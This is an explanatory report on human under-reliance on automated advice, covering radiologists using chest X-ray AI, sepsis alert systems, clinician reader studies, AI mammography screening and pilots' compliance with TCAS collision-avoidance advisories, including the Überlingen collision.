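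Overlap can even turn evidence for a finding into evidence against it. If 15% of patients have a finding and the AI predicts a 50% chance of it, that prediction alone is strong evidence for the finding. But if the radiologist has already seen a patch that usually leads to a higher prediction, 50% is a reason for doubt. The bottom row of this table assumes that such a prediction should multiply her odds by 0.8.

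| What the signal really adds (likelihood ratio) | Correct answer | Treats the ratio as 6, *b* = 1 | Treats the ratio as 6, *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 72% | 72% | 42% |
| 2 | 46% | 72% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 72% | 42% |

In the top row the signals don't overlap, so automation neglect alone produces the 42%. That is too low, but closer to the truth than the 30% she started with. As long as *d* = 1, a person who only underweights the AI moves in the right direction and never past the correct answer. Correct updating would also have changed any decision she changes, so the AI may fail to help but does no harm. Someone who neglects overlap can overshoot or move in the wrong direction, and may make a worse decision than without the AI.

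The middle row shows that the two errors can partly cancel. The radiologist gives the AI a low weight and reaches an estimate of 42%, close to the correct 46%. Persuading her to trust the AI more without explaining the overlap would push her estimate towards 72%.

### What the estimates show

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, using data from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without AI. These values come from the best-fitting version of the model, in which radiologists treat the AI's signal as independent of their own information. With these weights, the radiologist in the example would end at 43%. Versions that allowed for overlap fitted significantly worse. They also failed to reproduce the effect of AI predictions between 20% and 60%, which raised the radiologists' probabilities on average when correct updating would have lowered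 them.

The team also sorted the assessments by what neglecting overlap should do to them.

| If the radiologist ignores overlap, the signal looks | Share of assessments | Change in error with AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No stronger than it is, and in the right direction | 25.1% | −9.5 |
| Too strong, but in the right direction | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| As if it points the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 |

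The gains and losses almost cancel when weighted by their shares, so the average is flat. The fitted model predicts the same signs but much smaller effects, including an improvement of only 1.8 points in the top row.

The exact weights are less certain than the finding that radiologists ignored overlap. When the team adjusted the radiologists' unaided probabilities to match how often the panel found each condition, the estimates became 0.60 for *b* and 0.64 for *d*, which would mean the radiologists discounted their own information almost as heavily as the AI's. The version that ignored overlap still fitted best.

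Automation neglect is also guaranteed to be harmless only if *d* is exactly 1. With *d* at 0.88, a radiologist who starts at 32% would move to 34% after a signal that carried no information. That could change a decision, because the median radiologist in the experiment treated a false positive as half as bad as a missed finding, which implies recommending follow-up when the probability is above about 33%.

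Radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and the AI helped most in these cases. The data therefore don't fit the idea that radiologists, perhaps from fear of liability, raise their probabilities when the AI's is higher but are reluctant to rule anything out.

Overconfidence may explain part of the low weight people give AI. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people responded too little to AI predictions. Overrating the precision of their own information contributed more to this than underrating the AI did. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that people gave the AI too little weight even when it gave a qualitative recommendation instead of a probability. Its estimates suggest that they gave the AI less weight when they were more confident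 in their initial judgment.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) re-analysed data from the 227 radiologists across 15 findings, classing each probability as a yes or a no. By that measure, average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar unaided accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from the AI, by about half a percentage point per standard deviation. The link was not statistically significant under two other measures of confidence, so it only modestly supports the idea that better self-knowledge helps people use AI.

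### How much overlap does it take to do harm?

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) studied mathematically what happens when people neglect the overlap between an AI's information and their own. In one of their examples, a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. A single flag makes the disease 6.5% likely, while two independent flags make it 83% likely. If the AI flagged exactly the same patients as the doctor, its agreement would add nothing and the probability would stay at 6.5%. A doctor who took that agreement as independent confirmation would overestimate the probability by more than 75 percentage points.

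In their main model, the person and the AI each estimate a quantity from a set of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how precise each source is, but treats the two as independent. When λ is below one half, AI help always reduces the person's average error. When λ is above one half, it does so only if the AI's precision exceeds

(τ₀ + τ_H) × (2λ − 1)

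where τ_H is the precision of the person's own information and τ₀ is the precision of what was known beforehand. (Precision is one divided by the variance.)

Suppose τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and two thirds of the AI's clues overlap with the person's. An AI with a precision below 0.67 makes the person do worse. Above about 1.11, the AI does better alone than the person does with its help. Combining the two is best only between those values, and it is never best if the overlap exceeds 75%. Someone who allowed for the overlap correctly would benefit from the AI at any precision.

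This is a theory, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real work to future research. Their decision-maker also gives the AI its full weight, whereas the radiologists gave it little, which limited some of the damage from double counting.

### Splitting cases between people and AI

If radiologists updated their beliefs correctly in response to the AI's prediction, cost would be the only reason to leave them out of a case or withhold the prediction from them. Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with AI at each level of the AI's prediction, to find the best arrangement given how the radiologists actually behaved.

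Radiologists who saw the AI's prediction rarely did better than both the AI alone and radiologists alone. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its prediction helped radiologists, but they gave it so little weight that the AI alone did better, and without taking any of their time. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists alone did better than the AI, and seeing its prediction made them do worse.

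For airspace opacity, the team assumed that a radiologist's reading cost $10. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the best policy was to leave almost every case to the AI. If a missed diagnosis was costly enough, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read every case unaided, the most accurate split reduced the losses from wrong decisions and saved $4.90 per case.

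Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-authored the experiment, and the physician Eric Topol have since called for a clear division of work between AI systems and radiologists, in an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the best policy was slightly different. It was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and show people its prediction for the rest, although showing the prediction added a negligible benefit over leaving those cases to people.

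Splitting cases between AI and radiologists may be harder in a hospital than in these calculations, which treat one finding at a time. An AI may give a confident prediction about a patient's heart but an uncertain one about the lungs, so a radiologist still has to open the image. Radiologists may also judge cases differently if they know they receive only the difficult ones.

### How far the results carry

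CheXpert dates from 2019, and a more accurate AI would probably shift the best split towards automation. The problem of overlap might remain, because in Amin and colleagues' model λ stays about the same as an AI improves, if it uses the same kinds of information. An AI that also read clinical histories could change λ, and would remove some of the radiologists' advantage.

The comparison with the radiologists also depends on the panel. When Agarwal and colleagues instead used the average assessment of other participants as the standard, the AI beat only 43% or 48% of the radiologists, depending on whether those participants had seen the clinical history. Across the alternative standards, the average effect of AI help ranged from reducing error by 0.6 points to increasing it by 1.9 points. None of these results suggests a large average benefit, but a panel can be wrong, and an AI that correctly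 disagreed with it would be scored as less accurate. The benefit of clinical history is also open to question, because the five specialists had the history too. That benefit disappeared when the standard came from participants who saw only the X-ray.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at a US health system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned when to believe the AI, or they may have begun to defer to it. Agreement rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

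## What happens when clinicians ignore correct AI alerts and advice?

The best evidence that ignoring a correct alert can harm patients concerns sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. At five US hospitals, patients with sepsis were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed an automated alert within three hours. The comparison was not randomised, so slow responses may not explain the whole difference. Most other studies of refused advice use stored images or videos. Clinicians in these studies made avoidable mistakes when they refused correct advice, but their answers did not affect any patient's treatment.

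### A sepsis alert that most clinicians answered

The alerts at the five hospitals came from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Older sepsis alerts follow a fixed rule, such as two signs of inflammation throughout the body plus one sign of a failing organ. TREWS learned patterns from five years of records at three hospitals. It combines a patient's history and current condition into a risk score, and it accounts for other illnesses that can look like sepsis. When it raises an alert, a clinician can open a page in the patient's electronic record and enter an evaluation.

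In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) report that TREWS screened 469,419 hospital encounters over two years and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians evaluated 53% within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. With most other systems, staff respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts, or the hospital has to assign dedicated staff to handle them.

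Clinicians did not agree with every alert they evaluated, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of them. A doctor who overrides an alert after examining the patient may well be right. Staff came closest to ignoring the roughly 3,500 alerts that nobody evaluated and the about 5,000 left unevaluated for more than three hours. A missing evaluation still doesn't prove that the patient went untreated, because the team may have recognised the sepsis without opening the page.

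Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals about why they used the system. All of them preferred it to the rule-based alert it had replaced. One doctor called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for another blood test even after the doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. None of them fully understood the machine learning behind TREWS, and they did not think understanding its logic in an individual case would change their decisions. They had come to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients, and through colleagues' recommendations and published studies.

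The hospital had also made the alerts easier to check by having TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction, as clinicians had requested. This gave them less advance warning. Henry and colleagues think that clinicians may reject predictions that come too early to verify at the bedside. If so, an earlier alert could be less useful in practice, even though it leaves more time to act. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians mentioned evidence from trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later learning that the patient had sepsis.

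### Did slow responses cost lives?

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied patient outcomes at the same five hospitals, where 6,877 patients met the criteria for sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026), a review, reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. That was a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply mortality of about 14.3% with prompt confirmation and 17.6% without it. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it prevented about one death for every 30 patients.

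The 3.3-point figure is adjusted for differences between patients that the researchers could measure, but other differences may remain. Patients with obvious symptoms are likely to have their alerts confirmed quickly and to be treated quickly with or without an alert, while patients with vague symptoms may wait longer for both. A well-staffed ward may respond sooner to alerts and to everything else. Either pattern would make prompt confirmation look more beneficial than it was. But if clinicians hurry to confirm alerts for the sickest patients, who are more likely to die, the comparison would understate the benefit.

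A plausible mechanism is that patients get antibiotics sooner. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025), a review of machine-learning alerts in emergency departments, cites a finding from one multi-hospital system that patients got antibiotics about 1.8 hours sooner when staff promptly addressed its alerts. This comparison has the same weakness, because clinicians who answer alerts quickly may prescribe quickly anyway.

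Researchers can avoid much of this problem by randomising which patients' clinicians receive alerts. Al-Juhani and colleagues describe a randomised trial at an emergency department in Thailand in which 68% of patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of their initial assessment, compared with 60% under standard care. The alert therefore sped up treatment, but faster treatment does not necessarily improve survival. Al-Juhani and colleagues considered the evidence on patient outcomes inconsistent, and most of the 11 studies they reviewed were retrospective. An earlier meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* (2022), found lower mortality in hospitals with automated sepsis alerts. The benefit was smaller in intensive care, probably because staff there already monitor patients closely.

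These studies compare having an alert with not having one, so they do not directly measure the harm from ignoring it. The average for an alert group includes patients whose clinicians ignored the alert. If staff in the Thai trial ignored half of the alerts that could have sped up treatment, the gain of 8 percentage points came entirely from the other half, and acting on all of them might have doubled it.

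### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model updates each hospital patient's estimated risk of sepsis every 20 minutes. It is part of the electronic record software sold by the company Epic, which covers 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. In 2023, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, attributes this as much to alert fatigue and workload as to failures of the model.

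The model performed poorly, so the 13% is weaker evidence of severe under-reliance than it seems. Researchers at Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, while sending alerts for 18% of all patients. A patient with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis. Staff would therefore have had to evaluate eight such patients to find one case, as one of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

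A 12% chance of sepsis can still be worth checking, since it is well above the 4.8% threshold in the earlier hospital example. But that threshold applies only if staff don't already know about the sepsis. If doctors have already recognised it in three quarters of the true alerts, only 3% of all alerts can lead to better treatment. That is below the threshold, so ignoring the alerts becomes the better policy.

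Alerts from the Epic model often came too late. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments. Only 7.6% of the alerts preceded sepsis by six hours or less, and those alerts covered 14.7% of the sepsis cases. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis at any point in their stay, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The researchers dated sepsis from changes in recorded measurements, so its onset is uncertain.

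The Epic Sepsis Model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a blood culture. Mirugwe reports that its accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before a blood culture. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure. At Michigan, the model identified only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

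Epic replied that the model is meant to find patients whose sepsis is hard to recognise, and that each health system must choose its own balance between missed cases and false alarms. The Michigan team defined sepsis using criteria from public health agencies, whereas Epic defined it by the treatment patients received.

Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covers 227,091 inpatient encounters at four US health systems. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the new version gives the patient with sepsis the higher risk score 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system. It still produces many false alarms, so clinicians have less reason to ignore this version than the first, but still some. Many US medical trainees find sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful, according to *Evaluation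 of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026).

Staff were much more responsive to TREWS, which caught 82% of sepsis cases and was right in 38% of the alerts that clinicians evaluated. The corresponding figures for the Epic model at Michigan were 33% and 12%. Mirugwe thinks that involving clinicians in the design of TREWS helped it succeed, but notes that the systems also differed in their training data, what they predicted and how hospitals supported them. The response rates also don't measure quite the same thing, since a clinician can acknowledge an alert with a click and never evaluate it.

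Ignoring most alerts from the Epic model was therefore partly reasonable, but some of the ignored alerts were probably correct. At Michigan's rate, about 120 of every 1,000 alerts would be for patients with sepsis. The 13% figure doesn't measure how many of those patients were already receiving treatment, or whether any died because clinicians ignored the alert.

### Counting refusals of correct advice

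In a reader study, clinicians diagnose images or videos with known answers, both with and without AI, so researchers can count more precisely how often clinicians reject correct advice. These studies measure lost accuracy rather than harm to patients.

In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) showed 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, to 22 endoscopists. The endoscopists had to decide whether each video showed a cancer or precancerous growth. In 165 of 1,034 assessments (16%), the endoscopist gave a wrong diagnosis even though the AI's advice was correct.

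That percentage understates the problem because the 1,034 assessments include many in which the endoscopist needed no help. In 240 of them, the endoscopist was wrong without AI and the AI was right. The endoscopists corrected 86 of these mistakes (36%) and repeated the other 154. Overall, they were right 69% of the time without AI and 74% with it, while the AI's advice was right 85% of the time.

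In the remaining 11 of the 165 cases, endoscopists who had been right without AI gave a wrong answer after seeing correct advice. Roser and colleagues attribute these cases to algorithm aversion as well, but the endoscopists may have judged the same video differently the second time.

Distrust doesn't fully explain the refusals. In a survey after the experiment, the endoscopists rated the AI's predictions 3.8 out of 5 for trustworthiness on videos without a growth and 3.4 on videos with one. When interviewed, they often could not give a specific reason for disregarding the advice, except that it "did not feel right". The display may have mattered too. The AI marked suspicious areas with a coloured overlay, and in 82% of the successful corrections the overlay had stayed on screen continuously for more than three seconds. A flickering overlay may have looked like a false alarm.

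Dermatologists in another experiment rarely corrected their mistakes after seeing the AI's correct rating. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions each on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. After each rating, participants saw the AI's rating and could revise their own. They knew that the AI was right about 80% of the time. On 1,384 occasions, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right. The dermatologist switched to the correct answer in 139 of these (10%). When the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the right answer 86% of the time.

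AI advice raised the dermatologists' accuracy by only about one percentage point, to 65%. Following the AI every time would have raised it to 79%. The scoring exaggerates the failure somewhat, because Küper and colleagues counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" about a malignant lesion was still scored as wrong, although in a clinic that doubt might lead them to order a biopsy. But on average the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating, so most of them did not become unsure.

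Clinicians were much more willing to accept advice in a study of ear disease by Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. Thirteen ear, nose and throat doctors at a hospital in Seoul each diagnosed 100 images from inside the ear, then diagnosed them again three months later with the AI's predictions on screen. The AI diagnosed 95 of the images correctly. The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they rejected its recommendation in 104 of those. Their final diagnosis was right in 31.7% of the cases where they rejected the recommendation and 95.9% of those where they accepted it.

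The gap between those percentages may overstate the harm from rejecting the advice, because the AI may have been wrong more often in the cases the doctors rejected. The published counts indicate that the AI was right in between 64 and 69 of those 104 cases. The doctors were right in 33, so accepting the advice would have roughly doubled the number of correct diagnoses in those cases.

When a clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right, the clinician's answer after seeing the AI's advice was correct about 85% of the time in the ear study, 36% in the Barrett's study and 10% in the dermatology study. One possible reason for the gap is that the dermatologists had to reverse a judgment they had just made, whereas the ear doctors saw the AI's answer three months after their first diagnosis. The ear study's AI was also more accurate than the other two. Some of the ear doctors may also have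 improved during those three months, so part of the 85% may reflect learning rather than reliance on the AI.

### Experts and novices

More experienced clinicians tend to refuse more advice, but they may also be better at choosing what to refuse. The ear study gives the clearest comparison. The last column of this table shows how many diagnoses each group would have got right by accepting the AI's recommendation in every disagreement. It is a range because the exact number cannot be calculated from Yi and colleagues' counts.

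| Group | Disagreements with the AI | Recommendations rejected | Right after rejecting | Right in all disagreements | Right if they had always accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 26 (34%) | 11 (42%) | 59 | 61–63 |
| Senior residents | 187 | 30 (16%) | 14 (47%) | 166 | 162–168 |
| Junior residents | 236 | 48 (20%) | 8 (17%) | 187 | 212–219 |

The professors rejected the largest share of recommendations but lost only two to four correct diagnoses by doing so. Senior residents did about as well as they would have by always accepting. Junior residents lost at least 25 correct diagnoses because they rejected a fair number of recommendations and were usually wrong when they did. A hospital that used rejection rates alone to look for harmful under-reliance on this system would therefore wrongly focus on the professors.

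Only three professors took part, so their results may not be typical. Yi and colleagues also excluded every image on which the two specialists who set the correct answers had disagreed. Experienced doctors may have the most to add on those difficult images.

In the Barrett's study, the four experts corrected 28% of the mistakes that the AI's advice could have corrected, compared with 38% for the 18 non-experts. The experts made fewer such mistakes initially, and both groups ended up with a wrong diagnosis in about 19% of the cases where the AI was right. Roser and colleagues report that experts were significantly more likely to abandon a right answer despite correct advice, but this finding rests on the 11 cases that may reflect inconsistency, five of them from experts. The experts were also more confident than the non-experts whether or not they were right, which could make them harder to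 persuade.

Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists with more experience trusted and relied on the AI slightly less, but experience made no detectable difference to how much the AI helped. Accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points among those with up to five years of experience and by 1.1 points among the rest. Neither group relied on the AI enough for it to help much.

### Advice from language models

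Trials of chatbots and similar tools often compare doctors with and without the tool, which makes it hard to see when doctors reject its advice. In the 2026 ALLIANCE trial, summarised in Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), 82 physicians from seven hospitals diagnosed complex rheumatology cases. One group could consult Prof. Valmed, a certified diagnostic program based on a language model, and the other used conventional search tools. The share of cases where physicians' first choice was correct rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the program, and from 23.3% to 35.0% with the search tools. Physicians took 94 seconds per case with the program and 206 seconds with the search tools.

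Two thirds of the diagnoses were still wrong after physicians consulted the program. The physicians may have rejected correct suggestions, or the program may not have offered any. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to score the program's own answers on the same cases and check how each physician responded to them, as the reader studies did. The trial's researchers were concerned about over-reliance, which would also keep accuracy low if the program was often wrong.

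Ignoring advice from earlier language models was often sensible. Mirugwe cites a 2025 meta-analysis of 83 studies in which generative AI models diagnosed correctly 52.1% of the time, about 16 percentage points less often than expert physicians. Most of those studies had a high risk of bias, and the models they tested are now well out of date. A doctor who learned from such models to ignore AI advice may be wrong to ignore newer ones.

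### When a whole health system refuses

A hospital can also switch off alerts, so that its clinicians get no advice to follow or ignore. The University of Michigan stopped its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that a change in the kinds of patients admitted may have made the model less accurate, and notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time. The hospital probably lost little by pausing the model, given how it had performed there before the pandemic. It would have lost more by switching off a system as accurate as TREWS.

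A health system can also decide never to adopt a tool, even where the benefit is fairly well established, as it is in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women that compared radiologists supported by AI with the usual two radiologists working without it. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. For every 1,000 women with breast cancer, about 67 more would learn of it at screening. Interim results had also shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

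Because the trial assigned women at random, differences between patients or clinics are much less likely to explain its results than those of the TREWS study. But detecting more cancers does not prove that women live longer. A closer measure of harm is the number of cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings, after an apparently clear result. These were 12% less common with AI, a difference small enough to have arisen by chance. The trial shows that a screening programme without AI detects fewer cancers, and makes it plausible that this leaves some women worse off.

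Health systems that did not adopt the AI before the full results appeared in January 2026 had less reason to do so than they have now. Those still deciding may reasonably want to test it on their own patients first, since many US hospitals installed sepsis models without doing so. But testing takes time, and if the Swedish results hold elsewhere, each round of screening without AI will miss some cancers that the AI would have caught.

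## What happens when pilots do not follow collision warnings?

A pilot who does not follow a collision warning usually still misses the other aircraft, because many warnings come while the two are safely apart. In 2002, however, one crew descended despite a warning to climb, and 71 people died in the collision. European radar data suggest that pilots often respond to these warnings late or too weakly, but the data do not show how much danger this causes.

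### How the collision-avoidance system works

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. TCAS sends a radio signal about once a second, and transponders on nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. TCAS uses the replies to calculate how far away each aircraft is and how fast it is approaching, and to estimate how soon it will be at its closest. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

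If another aircraft may become a threat, TCAS issues a traffic advisory by announcing "traffic, traffic" and highlighting the aircraft's symbol on a display. This gives the crew time to look for the aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The cockpit instruments mark the vertical speeds to avoid in red and, on many aircraft, the speeds to aim for in green. As the situation changes, TCAS may strengthen, weaken or reverse the instruction.

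When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that their instructions are compatible. If one crew receives an instruction to descend, the other will not receive the same instruction. This coordination protects them only if neither crew does the opposite of its instruction.

TCAS follows fixed rules that engineers wrote, unlike the sepsis alerts in the previous section, which learned from data. Regulators can therefore test its rules in simulations and require every pilot to obey its instructions. They would find it harder to justify requiring people to obey a learned system that might fail in unfamiliar cases. But like pilots, people using learned systems may have to choose between following an automated instruction and trusting a colleague or their own eyes.

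### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft alone while a colleague rested, a practice the Swiss air navigation company had tolerated for years. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, the controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, and told the Tupolev to descend.

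The Boeing's captain was flying while the copilot was in the lavatory. Its TCAS issued a traffic advisory 50 seconds before the collision and an instruction to descend 14 seconds after that. About two seconds later, the autopilot was off and the Boeing was starting to descend. The Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb, but its crew kept descending, as the controller had instructed. On the cockpit recording, one of them points out the TCAS instruction to climb, and another answers that the controller is guiding them down.

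TCAS then instructed the Boeing to descend faster and the Tupolev to climb faster. The Boeing crew told the controller about their TCAS descent only 13 seconds before the collision. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. The crash killed the two Boeing pilots and all 60 passengers and nine crew on the Tupolev, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

Each aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would probably have passed well below it, and if the Tupolev had climbed, the Boeing would have passed below it. The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the controller. A pilot who ignores a coordinated instruction may move into the path of another pilot who is following theirs, whereas a doctor who ignores a sepsis alert can be right or wrong regardless of what other doctors do.

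The Tupolev crew had some excuse for descending against the advisory. BFU listed the descent as an immediate cause, along with the controller's late reaction, but it also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had published ambiguous procedures. National regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted them differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

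### The duty to follow an advisory

ICAO and national authorities then decided that TCAS instructions should take precedence over those of controllers, according to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023). *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, sets out pilots' current duties. Pilots must respond to a first resolution advisory (RA) within five seconds and to any later one within two and a half. They must follow every advisory even if they can see the other aircraft, unless doing so would endanger their own, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Warnings about stalling, wind shear and the ground take priority over RAs.

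IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the international associations of controllers and pilots, asks controllers to stop giving instructions once a pilot reports an advisory. A pilot who receives a conflicting instruction should reply "Unable, TCAS RA".

Crews have still followed controllers' instructions that contradicted TCAS. In 2011, a business jet climbing over Switzerland received an advisory to climb slightly faster, and the crew complied. Nine seconds later, a controller told them to descend, and they did, although the advisory to climb was still active. The jet passed an Airbus A319 with 50 feet of vertical and 0.6 nautical miles of horizontal separation. *TCAS RA Survey*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, reports that both of the jet's pilots were managers at their airline and that investigators could not explain why they had descended against the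 advisory.

Engineers have also made TCAS better at handling pilots who don't follow its instructions. According to EUROCONTROL, version 7.0 could fail to reverse an instruction when two aircraft were descending or climbing together within 100 feet of each other. This could happen when one crew followed TCAS and the other followed a controller, much as at Überlingen. Version 7.1 detects that one aircraft is not complying and reverses the instruction to the other. It does so only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the aircraft are closest, so it can't compensate every time a pilot doesn't comply.

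### How often do pilots comply?

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used radar recordings covering more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. The recordings contained 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, and 1,032 of these had enough information to score. By the study's main early measure, pilots had followed 38% after eight seconds and were flying in the opposite direction in 34%.

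That measure, Method A, compares an aircraft's vertical speed at a given moment with the speed the advisory requires. After other specialists questioned whether pilots could respond so quickly, the researchers added Method B, which allows five seconds for the pilot to react and assumes a normal rate of acceleration. It also gives credit when the vertical speed has changed enough in the right direction, even if it has not yet reached the required speed.

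| Response to first advisory | Method A, 8 seconds | Method A, 12 seconds | Method B, 8 seconds | Method B, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak, or no response | 24% | 17% | 40% | 34% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The 12-second figures cover only advisories that lasted that long, so the improvement under Method A does not come entirely from pilots catching up.

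Most of the responses that Method A classed as opposite probably came from pilots who were following the instruction but had not yet levelled off. For example, an aircraft may be climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS issues an instruction to level off. The pilot takes the permitted five seconds to react and then slows the climb at the standard rate, by about 480 feet per minute each second. After eight seconds, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. This can count as an opposite response under Method A, although the pilot has done what the standard expects and will be level less than two seconds later. Of the 348 responses classed as opposite at eight seconds under Method A, 315 were to level-off instructions. Under Method B, only one of the 759 responses to level-off instructions was opposite.

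Timing does not explain the poor response to instructions to climb or descend. By either method, pilots followed about a third of these at best. The clearest evidence comes from aircraft in level flight, whose pilots did not have to reverse an existing climb or descent. Of 38 such aircraft told to climb or descend, only two were following the instruction after eight seconds by Method B, and 24 showed no detectable response. Pilots who failed to respond were not simply slow. Among all aircraft told to climb, 35 had shown no response after eight seconds. Of the 22 whose advisory was still active four seconds later, none had begun to comply.

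Airline pilots followed 59% of advisories and business-jet pilots followed 40%, as measured by Method B at eight seconds. The researchers found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft.

Some crews fly with TCAS set to issue only traffic advisories, which is permitted after certain failures, such as the loss of an engine. In a two-week sample of 122,068 airline flights, 696 (0.6%) used this setting for at least five minutes at or above 10,000 feet. Michalski and Drozdowski believe most of these crews selected it by mistake, though equipment faults may explain some cases. In European airliners, leaving a system off is therefore much rarer than responding to it weakly or late.

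### How much danger results?

The radar study cannot show what happens when pilots do not follow collision warnings, because it does not establish how close the aircraft would have come without TCAS. The other aircraft may also have manoeuvred, and a later advisory may have led the pilot to correct the first mistake.

In the closest encounters, crews who followed an instruction to descend seemed to keep more vertical separation from the other aircraft, but there were few cases. By Method A, separation averaged 407 feet in the four cases where crews followed the instruction, 295 feet in the twelve where their response was too weak, and 60 feet in the two where they did the opposite. For instructions to stop climbing, the order was reversed. Separation averaged 615 feet for crews who followed them and 872 feet for crews whom Method A classed as doing the opposite. The second group probably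 levelled off a little later, at the altitude they had already been heading for.

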